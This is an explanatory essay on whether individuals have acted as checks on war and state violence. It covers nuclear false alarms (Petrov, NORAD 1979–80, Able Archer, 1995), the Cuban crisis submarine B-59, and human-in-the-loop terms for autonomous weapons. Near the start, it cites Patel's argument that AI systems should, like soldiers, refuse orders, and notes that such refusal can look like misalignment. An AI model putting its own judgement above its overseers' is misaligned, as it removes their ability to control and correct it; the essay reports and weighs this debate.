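# Human judgement as a check on war and state violence: nuclear near-misses, the Berlin Wall, atrocities, and the case for and against removing people from military command

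## What does it mean for a person to be a check on violence?

Governments use force through chains of people. A leader decides, ministers and commanders pass the decision down, and a soldier or missile crew acts on it. Information travels up the chain, from a radar operator or a policeman on the street to whoever decides. Anyone along the chain may doubt a report, withhold agreement or decline an order. People have long argued about how often such individuals have prevented killing and whether anyone should count on them. The argument has practical consequences now that armed forces are giving parts of these chains to machines.

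Dwarkesh Patel made the strong version of the claim in March 2026, writing in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that some of the biggest catastrophes in history did not happen "because the boots on the ground refused to follow orders". His two examples were the East German border guards who did not shoot when the Berlin Wall opened in 1989 and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be false. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and he drew a conclusion about the morals AI systems should have. The historical claim can be tested without that conclusion. It holds only if a catastrophe was on its way, somebody had given an order, and the refusal averted the catastrophe. Any of these could be false in a given case.

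The two examples are also different kinds of act. Nobody had ordered Petrov to attack anything. His job was to say whether a warning was true. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm, but Patel says Petrov refused to alert them at all.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated system come from control engineering. With a human in the loop, a weapon or command system cannot use force until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no one approves or supervises the use of force, and the weapon is autonomous, meaning that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on such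 weapons, sorted robotic weapons into these three groups, but it also counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. The Pentagon's own labels (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous) roughly match these groups, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). One machine can belong to more than one group. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can fly a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

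Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which steps the loop includes. *Principles into Practice* describes a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft and fires a radar-guided missile, which then guides itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the missile's guidance.

A more serious complaint is that the terms describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop just as much as one who understands the situation and can change the result. He borrows from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price a list of nine roles that people play in automated decisions. Some of the roles could prevent a killing, such as correcting errors or slowing the process down. Others could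 not, such as taking the blame or being a "warm body" whose job somebody wanted to preserve. Petrov and the border guards were all in the loop, and so were soldiers who fired on crowds under orders.

### Three kinds of check

Human checks on violence can be grouped by what the person does. In an assessment check, a person judges whether a report is true before passing it on, as Petrov did. A consent check requires two or more people to agree before force is used. American nuclear forces, for example, have a two-person rule, under which no single person except the president can have control of a nuclear weapon. In a refusal check, a person who receives an order declines it, delays it or only appears to carry it out, like a soldier who shoots over the heads of a crowd.

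One person's "no" has a different effect in each case. Under a rule that requires everyone's consent, a single refusal stops the action. A soldier who refuses an order has no such rule behind him, so the order still stands and his superior can give it to someone else. If a person assessing a warning dismisses it, his superiors may never have to decide how to respond, even if the warning is true.

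People sometimes improvise a check where the rules provide none. During the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, thinks this may have been prudent but calls it a bad precedent. He similarly worries that, to the extent that officers who refuse orders are an effective safeguard, they weaken civilian control of the military. Patel concedes a similar point about machines, writing that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". An officer willing to disobey a murderous order may also disobey a lawful one that he dislikes.

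### The nuclear chain

Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero, also set out the American chain minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He assumes a Russian missile attack and an American launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, handle the early steps. The right-hand column below applies the three kinds of check to his timeline.

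| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who can stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles and sends the data to the warning centres | Nobody; this step is automatic |
| 1–4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Duty staff, by doubting the data (assessment) |
| 4–10 | Staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach; the head of Strategic Command briefs him on the threat and his options | Commanders and advisers, by casting doubt or arguing (assessment) |
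| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight; the president deliberates | The president, by waiting or by ordering nothing |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon war room sends the order | War-room staff, by not sending it (refusal) |
| 20–22 | Launch crews match the order's codes against their own, unlock the missiles and fire | Crew members, none of whom can act alone (consent, refusal) |
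| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nobody |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | Nobody |

The two-person rule binds everyone in this chain except the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says his advisers may counsel him but must then transmit and implement what he orders. Blair writes that the defense secretary offers advice if the president asks for it but does not have to confirm the launch, contrary to what many people believe.

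The crews at the bottom of the chain of command check that the order is genuine, but they cannot check whether the warning behind it was true. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and John Hyten, its head at the time, said publicly in November 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal launch order. Blair found this unconvincing, partly because the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, and the senior commanders receive it at the same moment. Strategic Command could try to cancel the order, but the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

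The best chance to stop a mistaken launch is therefore in the early steps, where people judge the warning. The Soviet chain of 1983 began similarly. Petrov reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader.

Checking whether a warning is a false alarm does not help if a president decides to strike first, because there is no warning to doubt. Other people can then only try to dissuade the president before the order is given, or refuse to carry it out afterwards.

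### The chain behind a crowd

The second chain starts with a leader who wants a protest to end. He tells a ministry, usually interior or defence. The ministry turns his wish into an instruction for a regional commander, who picks the units and decides what ammunition they carry. An officer on the street decides when to give the order, and soldiers or police fire.

Each of these people can obstruct the order, often without openly refusing it. An official at the ministry can ask for it in writing. The regional commander can report that his units are not ready, or send them without live rounds. The officer can decide that the crowd is peaceful, or that his orders allow him to let it through. The soldier can aim high or go home. Soldiers or police defect when they stop enforcing the government's orders altogether, by refusing, deserting or changing sides.

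Armies have many layers of command because human attention is limited. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that no commander can give direct orders to each of 10,000 soldiers, so armies need squads, platoons, companies and battalions. These layers also increase the number of people who must go along with an order before it takes effect.

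The chain of command behind an order to fire on a crowd differs from the nuclear one in ways that affect whether people refuse. It usually runs over hours or days instead of half an hour. The order passes through several people, each of whom may soften or harden it. The troops at the end can see the people they are about to shoot. They can also see one another, so refusal may spread along the line, but so may panic. One frightened soldier can start a massacre even if most of the unit holds fire, a problem that the two-person rule removes for nuclear weapons.

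A ruler who doubts that his troops will obey may never give the order. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that robots would let dictators crack down on their own people without fear that the troops would turn on them. By 2025, in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, it expected autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as in war. If the fear of defection does restrain rulers, it works without anyone having to refuse, so it will be mostly missing from a history made up of famous refusals.

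### Three tests

Whether a person acted as a check on violence depends partly on whether violence was ordered, or at least likely. Disobeying an order to shoot is different from not shooting on a tense night when no order was given, and how we judge the Berlin border guards depends largely on which of these happened. Likelihood is often a matter of degree, since the same false alarm is more dangerous in the middle of a crisis than in a quiet month.

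Was this person's act necessary? If he had followed routine, the warning or order might have moved on to the next link in the chain of command, or something else might already have stopped it, such as a second sensor that showed nothing.

One person's judgement was not decisive if someone else in the chain would have stopped the violence anyway. An officer's doubt may be all that keeps a warning from going past his desk, but if three sceptical superiors would have stopped it later, he deserves credit for good judgement and not for preventing a war.

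A false alarm that Blair dates to 1979 shows how the tests can change who gets credit for preventing violence. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in a middle-of-the-night call that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski told Blair thirty years later that his biggest worry had been how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and needed an immediate nuclear response. He was getting ready to ring Carter when another call told him it was a false alarm. The case partly passes the first test, because violence was at least possible. But Brzezinski, the obvious human in the loop, was preparing to urge a nuclear response, and the correction from the warning system below him stopped the process. Carter was never asked to decide, so whether he would have stopped it is unknown.

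The same uncertainty applies to other near-misses, since Blair writes that even the really close calls of the Cold War never reached the president. Several people further up the chain of command could still have stopped a launch, but they were never tested. Blair thinks the top of the chain is strongly biased towards launching, because staff work from checklists, everyone expects the president to approve, and he may have six minutes or less to decide. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the current system reply that nothing requires a president to launch on warning and that American forces can survive a first strike. How much a duty officer's doubt mattered depends heavily on which side is right about the people above him. Blair's evidence also suggests that more warnings now get past the lower ranks. In the decade before 2018, as more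 countries tested missiles, warnings of ambiguous threats reached presidents multiple times.

### What a delay can buy

Someone who cannot stop violence can often delay it, and in the nuclear chain a few minutes may be enough. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams must give their first verdict at minute four, but ground radar data arrives only between minutes ten and fifteen. Until then, the alarm is based on satellite data alone. If that data is wrong, the radars will find no missiles. An officer who holds out for ten minutes therefore only has to wait for the radar results, which is much less demanding than guessing correctly whether the alarm is real.

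If the attack is real, a president who waits too long may lose the missiles in their silos. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* puts the total time for warning, briefing and decision at 18 to 28 minutes at most, and missiles from submarines close to the coast can arrive in 15 minutes. The president would still have his own submarines, which in Blair's view can wait months for instructions. For that reason, Blair wanted to scrap both the silo missiles and launch on warning.

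When an officer facing a crowd waits for written confirmation of an order, people have time to change their minds. The protesters may go home, the leader may lose his nerve, or word may arrive that the regiment across town is refusing too. The delay can also give the ministry time to find a regiment that will shoot. Delay can protect the crowd only if events move at a human pace. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when automated systems send prices swinging, but Scharre told Rodriguez that war has no equivalent way to pause the fighting once machines are acting faster than people can follow.

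## Did duty officers prevent nuclear war when warning systems gave false alarms?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, where the Soviet military received data from its early-warning satellites. The satellite system, Oko ("eye"), had formally entered service only nine months earlier. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Oko was meant to give Soviet leaders more time to decide what to do in an attack. Ground radars could detect American warheads only after they had risen over the horizon, which might leave 15 minutes, while satellites that detected the missiles at launch might give leaders 30.

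The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields from a grazing angle. Its operators had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But it was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. Forden and colleagues guess that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like missile exhaust. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which is consistent with this explanation.

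The computer first reported a single launch. A few minutes later it reported more, five in all, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also tried to confirm the launches by eye but could not, which Chatham House attributes to bad weather. The console gave the warning the highest possible reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because he did not think a warning from the system could be that certain.

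He also doubted the warning because he thought a sudden American attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He knew that the system was new and unreliable, having spent weeks debugging its main computer. No radar had confirmed the launches, but this was weak evidence at first because the radars could not yet have detected any missiles. Petrov, who was on duty only because a colleague was ill, later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

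According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently all the way to the General Staff. Petrov then reported to the next command centre up that he judged the alarm to be false. He could not have hidden it from his superiors, and he did not try to. Popular accounts of what he did are wrong. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, as does Patel. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had earlier written that he took no action.

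Petrov still needed nerve to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, because the satellites' designers were proud that a computer assessed the launches instead of a person. He believed the investigators later tried to make him the scapegoat so that nobody had to admit the hardware had flaws.

### Would a confirmed alarm have started a war?

In a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig praised Petrov's decision but doubted that it had averted a nuclear war. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, planning instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The popular story is true only if the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, which people assume because the United States was.

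One reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so leaders who wanted radar to confirm a satellite alarm would have had almost no time left to fire before the warheads landed. They could also risk waiting, because they did not need many launchers to survive. According to a Soviet document cited by Podvig, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and those would destroy 80 targets in the United States.

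A Soviet launch therefore took several steps. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If General Staff officers validated an alarm, the duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leaders, who could then issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone, whereas an American president can. After the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only then would the leaders decide whether to fire.

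Before the launch procedure could begin, Petrov's alarm had to get past three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers there had seen false alarms before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode while showing the equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody had started the launch procedure, though that would be alarmingly late in a country that launches on warning. In another incident, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. All but one recognised it as a mistake and ignored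 it.

Chatham House takes the danger more seriously and argues that a confirmed alarm could have led Soviet leaders to issue the preliminary command. People who expect an attack are more likely to believe a report of one, and since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a first strike. Yuri Andropov, who had started the operation as head of the KGB, was leading the country by 1983. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace for an American spy plane, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

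Podvig's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion might suggest. He acknowledges that there are almost no Soviet documents on these accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 2022 he wrote that someone would certainly have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but also that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. By 2025 he was making the more defensible claim that others would "likely" have caught the error.

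If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his superiors might have waited about 15 minutes before the radars showed no missiles, because the satellites gave perhaps that much more warning than the radars. The leaders could have issued the preliminary command in that time, as Podvig says the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. The command would have enabled Soviet missiles to launch, which they normally could not do. But a war would have required a second error. The leaders would have had to either abandon their plan and launch on the warning alone, which the system technically allowed, or mistake something else for a nuclear explosion.

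Petrov's case therefore passes the first test only weakly, because nobody had ordered an attack and the alarm made one possible but not likely. The alarm had already gone beyond his desk, so his report could not have stopped it there. His report probably helped his superiors reach the right answer sooner, but it was very probably not decisive, given how much else would have had to fail for war to start. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

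### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American duty officers had less backup if they misjudged an alarm, because the United States had the option of launching on warning, but they had better data. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms, describes four command posts that watched for an attack: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. The satellites, and the radars that looked for submarine missiles, sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and sent its results to the other posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's figures with data he received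 directly from some of the sensors.

When something looked odd, the four posts held a conference call, of which there were three levels:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that there was or was not a threat.
- A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions such as getting command aircraft ready to fly.
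- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

Display conferences, the first level, were routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 the posts held 3,703 about harmless events and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms went to the second level. The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* (1980) reported these figures as 147 false alarms, four of which led to precautions, but at least one of the four involved real missiles. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be on an unusual course. The senators also found that, before June 1980, nobody had kept records of false messages caused by computer faults, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year.

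The most serious alarms came from inside the system. The times in the table run from the first false display.

| Date | What the screens showed | Precautions | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off | Under 6 minutes until officers judged it false |
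| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC and 9,000 at the Pentagon's backup | None | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | At SAC 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020; later 200 and then 220 at the Pentagon | Bomber crews started their engines; a command plane took off in the Pacific | 32 minutes until the conference ended |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at its backup | Bomber crews started their engines | 4 minutes for the conference, 17 for the SAC alert |

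In November 1979 a simulated attack for testing NORAD's computers somehow got onto the live screens. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the failure in a report to President Carter, which Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom (1979), forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that NORAD took six minutes to determine that no attack was under way, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

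Accounts also differ over how far the military reacted. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no one had ordered any extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes, including the launch of the president's plane without the president aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

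A faulty chip worth less than fifty cents caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens, which got their data by a different route, stayed normal, and nobody there could see what the other posts were seeing.

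On 3 June the first missiles appeared on SAC's screens at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. SAC's staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft anyway, as his instructions required at any indication of an attack. The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines. Then new missiles appeared, first at SAC and later at the Pentagon, where one display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Duty officers could tell that the warnings were false because their sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed at random, and each post had a different count.

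Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the machines' errors. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the human safeguards had worked well but that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

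Podvig's minute-by-minute reconstruction for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) is harsher, asking why officers who had decided that the data were false took half an hour to stop. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything and at 2:40 that the information was false. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. The senators wrote that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The higher conference triggered its own checklist, and the Pacific command plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, SAC's crews started their engines again.

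This criticism is fair, but starting an aircraft's engines is easy to reverse, and the officers took only the checklist steps that they could undo. How they would have behaved on a worse night is uncertain. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these alarms, argues that the alarms might have been much more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if there had been a political crisis. The first was quite possible. In March 1980 American sensors had detected Soviet submarine-launched missiles, and if the chip had failed that day, the satellites would have shown launches too.

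Officers at several posts independently saw that the data were wrong in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so no single officer deserves the credit. If one had been fooled, the others would probably have corrected him. Much of the credit belongs to whoever decided to connect the sensors directly to all four posts. SAC has since told its duty officer to compare the two sets of data, under most conditions, before he sends crews to their aircraft.

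### The night Brzezinski's telephone rang

The call that had Brzezinski preparing to urge a nuclear response almost certainly came on 3 June 1980, not in 1979 as Blair says. The National Security Archive also dated the call to 1979, on 9 November, when it published its documents in 2012. The Archive relied on a memoir by Robert Gates, a former aide on the National Security Council staff, who blamed the alarm on exercise tapes.

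The November alarm is a poor fit because officers dismissed it in about six minutes, which left little time for three separate telephone calls. Officials also told reporters that they had not thought the alarm urgent enough to notify senior people, according to a press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). This is weaker evidence, since officials might well have wanted to keep such a call quiet.

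Odom's calls to Brzezinski fit the June 1980 alarm much better than the November one. The June alarm came in the middle of the night and lasted half an hour. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) puts the threat assessment call in the early morning of 3 June, and a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom as having monitored that call "last night". The 2,200 missiles reported in his second call to Brzezinski also point to June, because a chip turning zeros into twos could produce that number. The number in the first call is less helpful, since Blair gives it as 220 and Gates as about 250. Kimball moved the calls to June 1980 after the Archive released new documents, but he kept the explanation for the November alarm.

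Another candidate is the night of 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon did wake Odom at four in the morning. A West Coast radar had reported one submarine-launched missile about to land off Oregon, but it had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski about it afterwards in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to spend his last four or five minutes. But the alarm involved a single missile, and Brzezinski was not on the call.

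The correct date makes Brzezinski's story more worrying. In October, Odom had learned of the alarm by joining a threat assessment conference. If he learned of the June alarm in the same way, he joined no earlier than 2:49, when the duty officers had already decided that the data were false. Brzezinski would then have been preparing to recommend a nuclear response to the president for an attack that nobody in the command posts believed in. The duty officers had judged the data correctly, but for several minutes their conclusion did not reach Brzezinski. Two days later, Brzezinski (1980) sent the Pentagon a fact sheet on the incident, which Carter had read that morning. According to the fact sheet, there had been strong indications throughout that the data were spurious.

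### Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. New message formats, long radio silences and a move to an alternate war headquarters set it apart from earlier years and could have alarmed Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union put air units in Eastern Europe on higher alert and, according to Chatham House, also moved nuclear missiles to their launch sites.

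Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and told his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised him to wait and watch, because there was not enough evidence to justify a higher alert. Minter agreed, and the Soviet forces stood down when the exercise ended. Under standard procedure, the two men would have informed their superiors, who might have decided otherwise.

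Whether there was a war to prevent is in dispute. Soviet leaders hardly mention the exercise in their memoirs, but the scale of the Soviet alert suggests that they helped order it. An American alert might have only puzzled them if they did not fear an attack. It might have confirmed their fears if they did, although both sides would still have had to take many more steps before anyone fired. Perroots's advice was probably necessary to keep the American alert level unchanged, since Minter asked for it and followed it. But Minter could have overruled him, so both men were responsible for the decision.

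Perroots was also lucky. American intelligence had failed to send its reports of the Soviet alert to the people who most needed them, so he did not know how large the alert was. He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known. He stayed calm partly because he had too little information, and better intelligence might have led him to recommend a more dangerous response.

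The last well-known false alarm came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was bigger than anything previously launched there, and it looked like a missile from an American submarine on a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had sent a notice in advance, but it probably never reached the radar's operators.

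President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders in a nuclear emergency, to confer with his commanders. Many later accounts treat this as the closest a president has come to launching. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase during the incident. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after. Even if he did use it, the procedure at that point allowed at most a preliminary command, and no account suggests that he gave one.

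So far as anyone knows, nobody in 1995 had to doubt an order or talk a president out of anything. The incident barely passes the first test, if at all, and the other two don't apply because there is no person to judge. Better handling of Norway's letter would have prevented the incident, and Norway has since changed how it sends such notices.

The Soviet policy of waiting for explosions before launching did more than any duty officer to keep these false alarms from leading to nuclear war, but Russia may no longer follow it. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the procedure has probably changed little because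 the geography has not changed. If he is wrong, Russian leaders could now launch on a false alarm that a duty officer had mistakenly confirmed, without waiting for explosions.

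## Has one person's refusal ever stopped a nuclear launch?

Nobody had ordered anyone to fire during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. In two stories from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a launch was closer. In one, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to use a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer talked him out of it. In the other, American missile crews on Okinawa received a launch order and a captain stopped them. The submarine story is better known. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said at a conference in Havana that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Sullivan, *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, 2002).

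The submarine, B-59, was one of four diesel boats that left the Kola peninsula on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). The American crews hunting the submarines did not know about the torpedoes. They had orders to make the submarines surface without attacking them, and they signalled by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the Soviet commanders say they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012).

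### Three versions of one night

Vadim Orlov, who led the team on B-59 that intercepted American radio traffic, says the danger arose on 27 October while the submarine was under water. In his account, translated by the National Security Archive as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the batteries were almost flat, the compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The explosions went on for about four hours. After an unusually strong one, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then got his anger under control, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not record what either man told Savitsky.

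Arkhipov was chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade. His only known public account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died, which the Archive published in English in 2022. In it, he says the danger came after B-59 had surfaced at night among American destroyers and aircraft. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells. Just before the first burst, a plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and for a few moments Savitsky could not give orders or understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that without the searchlights, Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and once the submarine was submerged, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the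 shells were going past.

In this account, temporary blindness did more to prevent a disaster than anyone's argument. Arkhipov claimed no credit and did not discuss the nuclear torpedo. But he had reason to leave things out, because a newspaper had published the torpedo story in 1995 and he regarded the article as part of a plot to defame the Soviet navy's leaders.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, supplied the missing details in a 2012 interview described by the National Security Archive (2022). He said that Savitsky believed the war had begun, called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer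 in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov's account is the best evidence that Arkhipov intervened, but Ketov was on his own submarine at the time. Two officers from B-59 supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but neither saw what happened on the tower. Ketov's account is also hard to reconcile with Burr and Blanton's statement ten years earlier that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov may have changed his mind, or the commanders may have been protecting a dead comrade's reputation.

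Documents from the time provide little evidence either way. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 describes the American pursuit but no incident on B-59. The Archive thinks the commanders were hiding it, though the report would look the same if there had been nothing to hide. The historian Sergey Radchenko hoped that papers the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 would settle whether the incident happened, but they did not mention it. He told Meduza, in *Closer now than ever* (2024), that the omission proves nothing by itself, but that the story still depends entirely on oral history.

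Historians who have compared the accounts disagree about whether the Cuban Missile Crisis ended peacefully because of luck. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, found many contradictions among nine published accounts and argues that nobody on either side deserves to be called the man who saved the world. He also denies that the peaceful ending was good luck. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, says that sheer luck, more than anything else, saved the world.

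Judging by the testimonies, an exhausted captain probably talked about using the torpedo, or began to have it readied, and Arkhipov was probably one of the people who calmed him. Either step was still far from a launch. Orlov himself thinks an accident with the weapon was the greater danger, given the state of the men and machinery.

### Where the three votes came from

Accounts differ on whether Arkhipov cast a veto. In the popular version, the captain could fire only if all three senior officers agreed, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells it this way but warns that the details are controversial. Sullivan's 2002 report from Havana also describes the vote and attributes the story to Orlov. But in the account by Orlov that the Archive translated, there is no vote, and Savitsky decides himself after consulting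 two officers. In another report from the same conference, Lloyd's *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis, Forum Is Told*, an officer persuades the captain to wait for instructions from Moscow.

A rule requiring other officers' consent may well have existed. Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the Archive's Russian programmes and interviewed Ketov, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. A common explanation is that a submarine normally needed only its captain and political officer to agree, and that B-59 also needed Arkhipov's agreement because he, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

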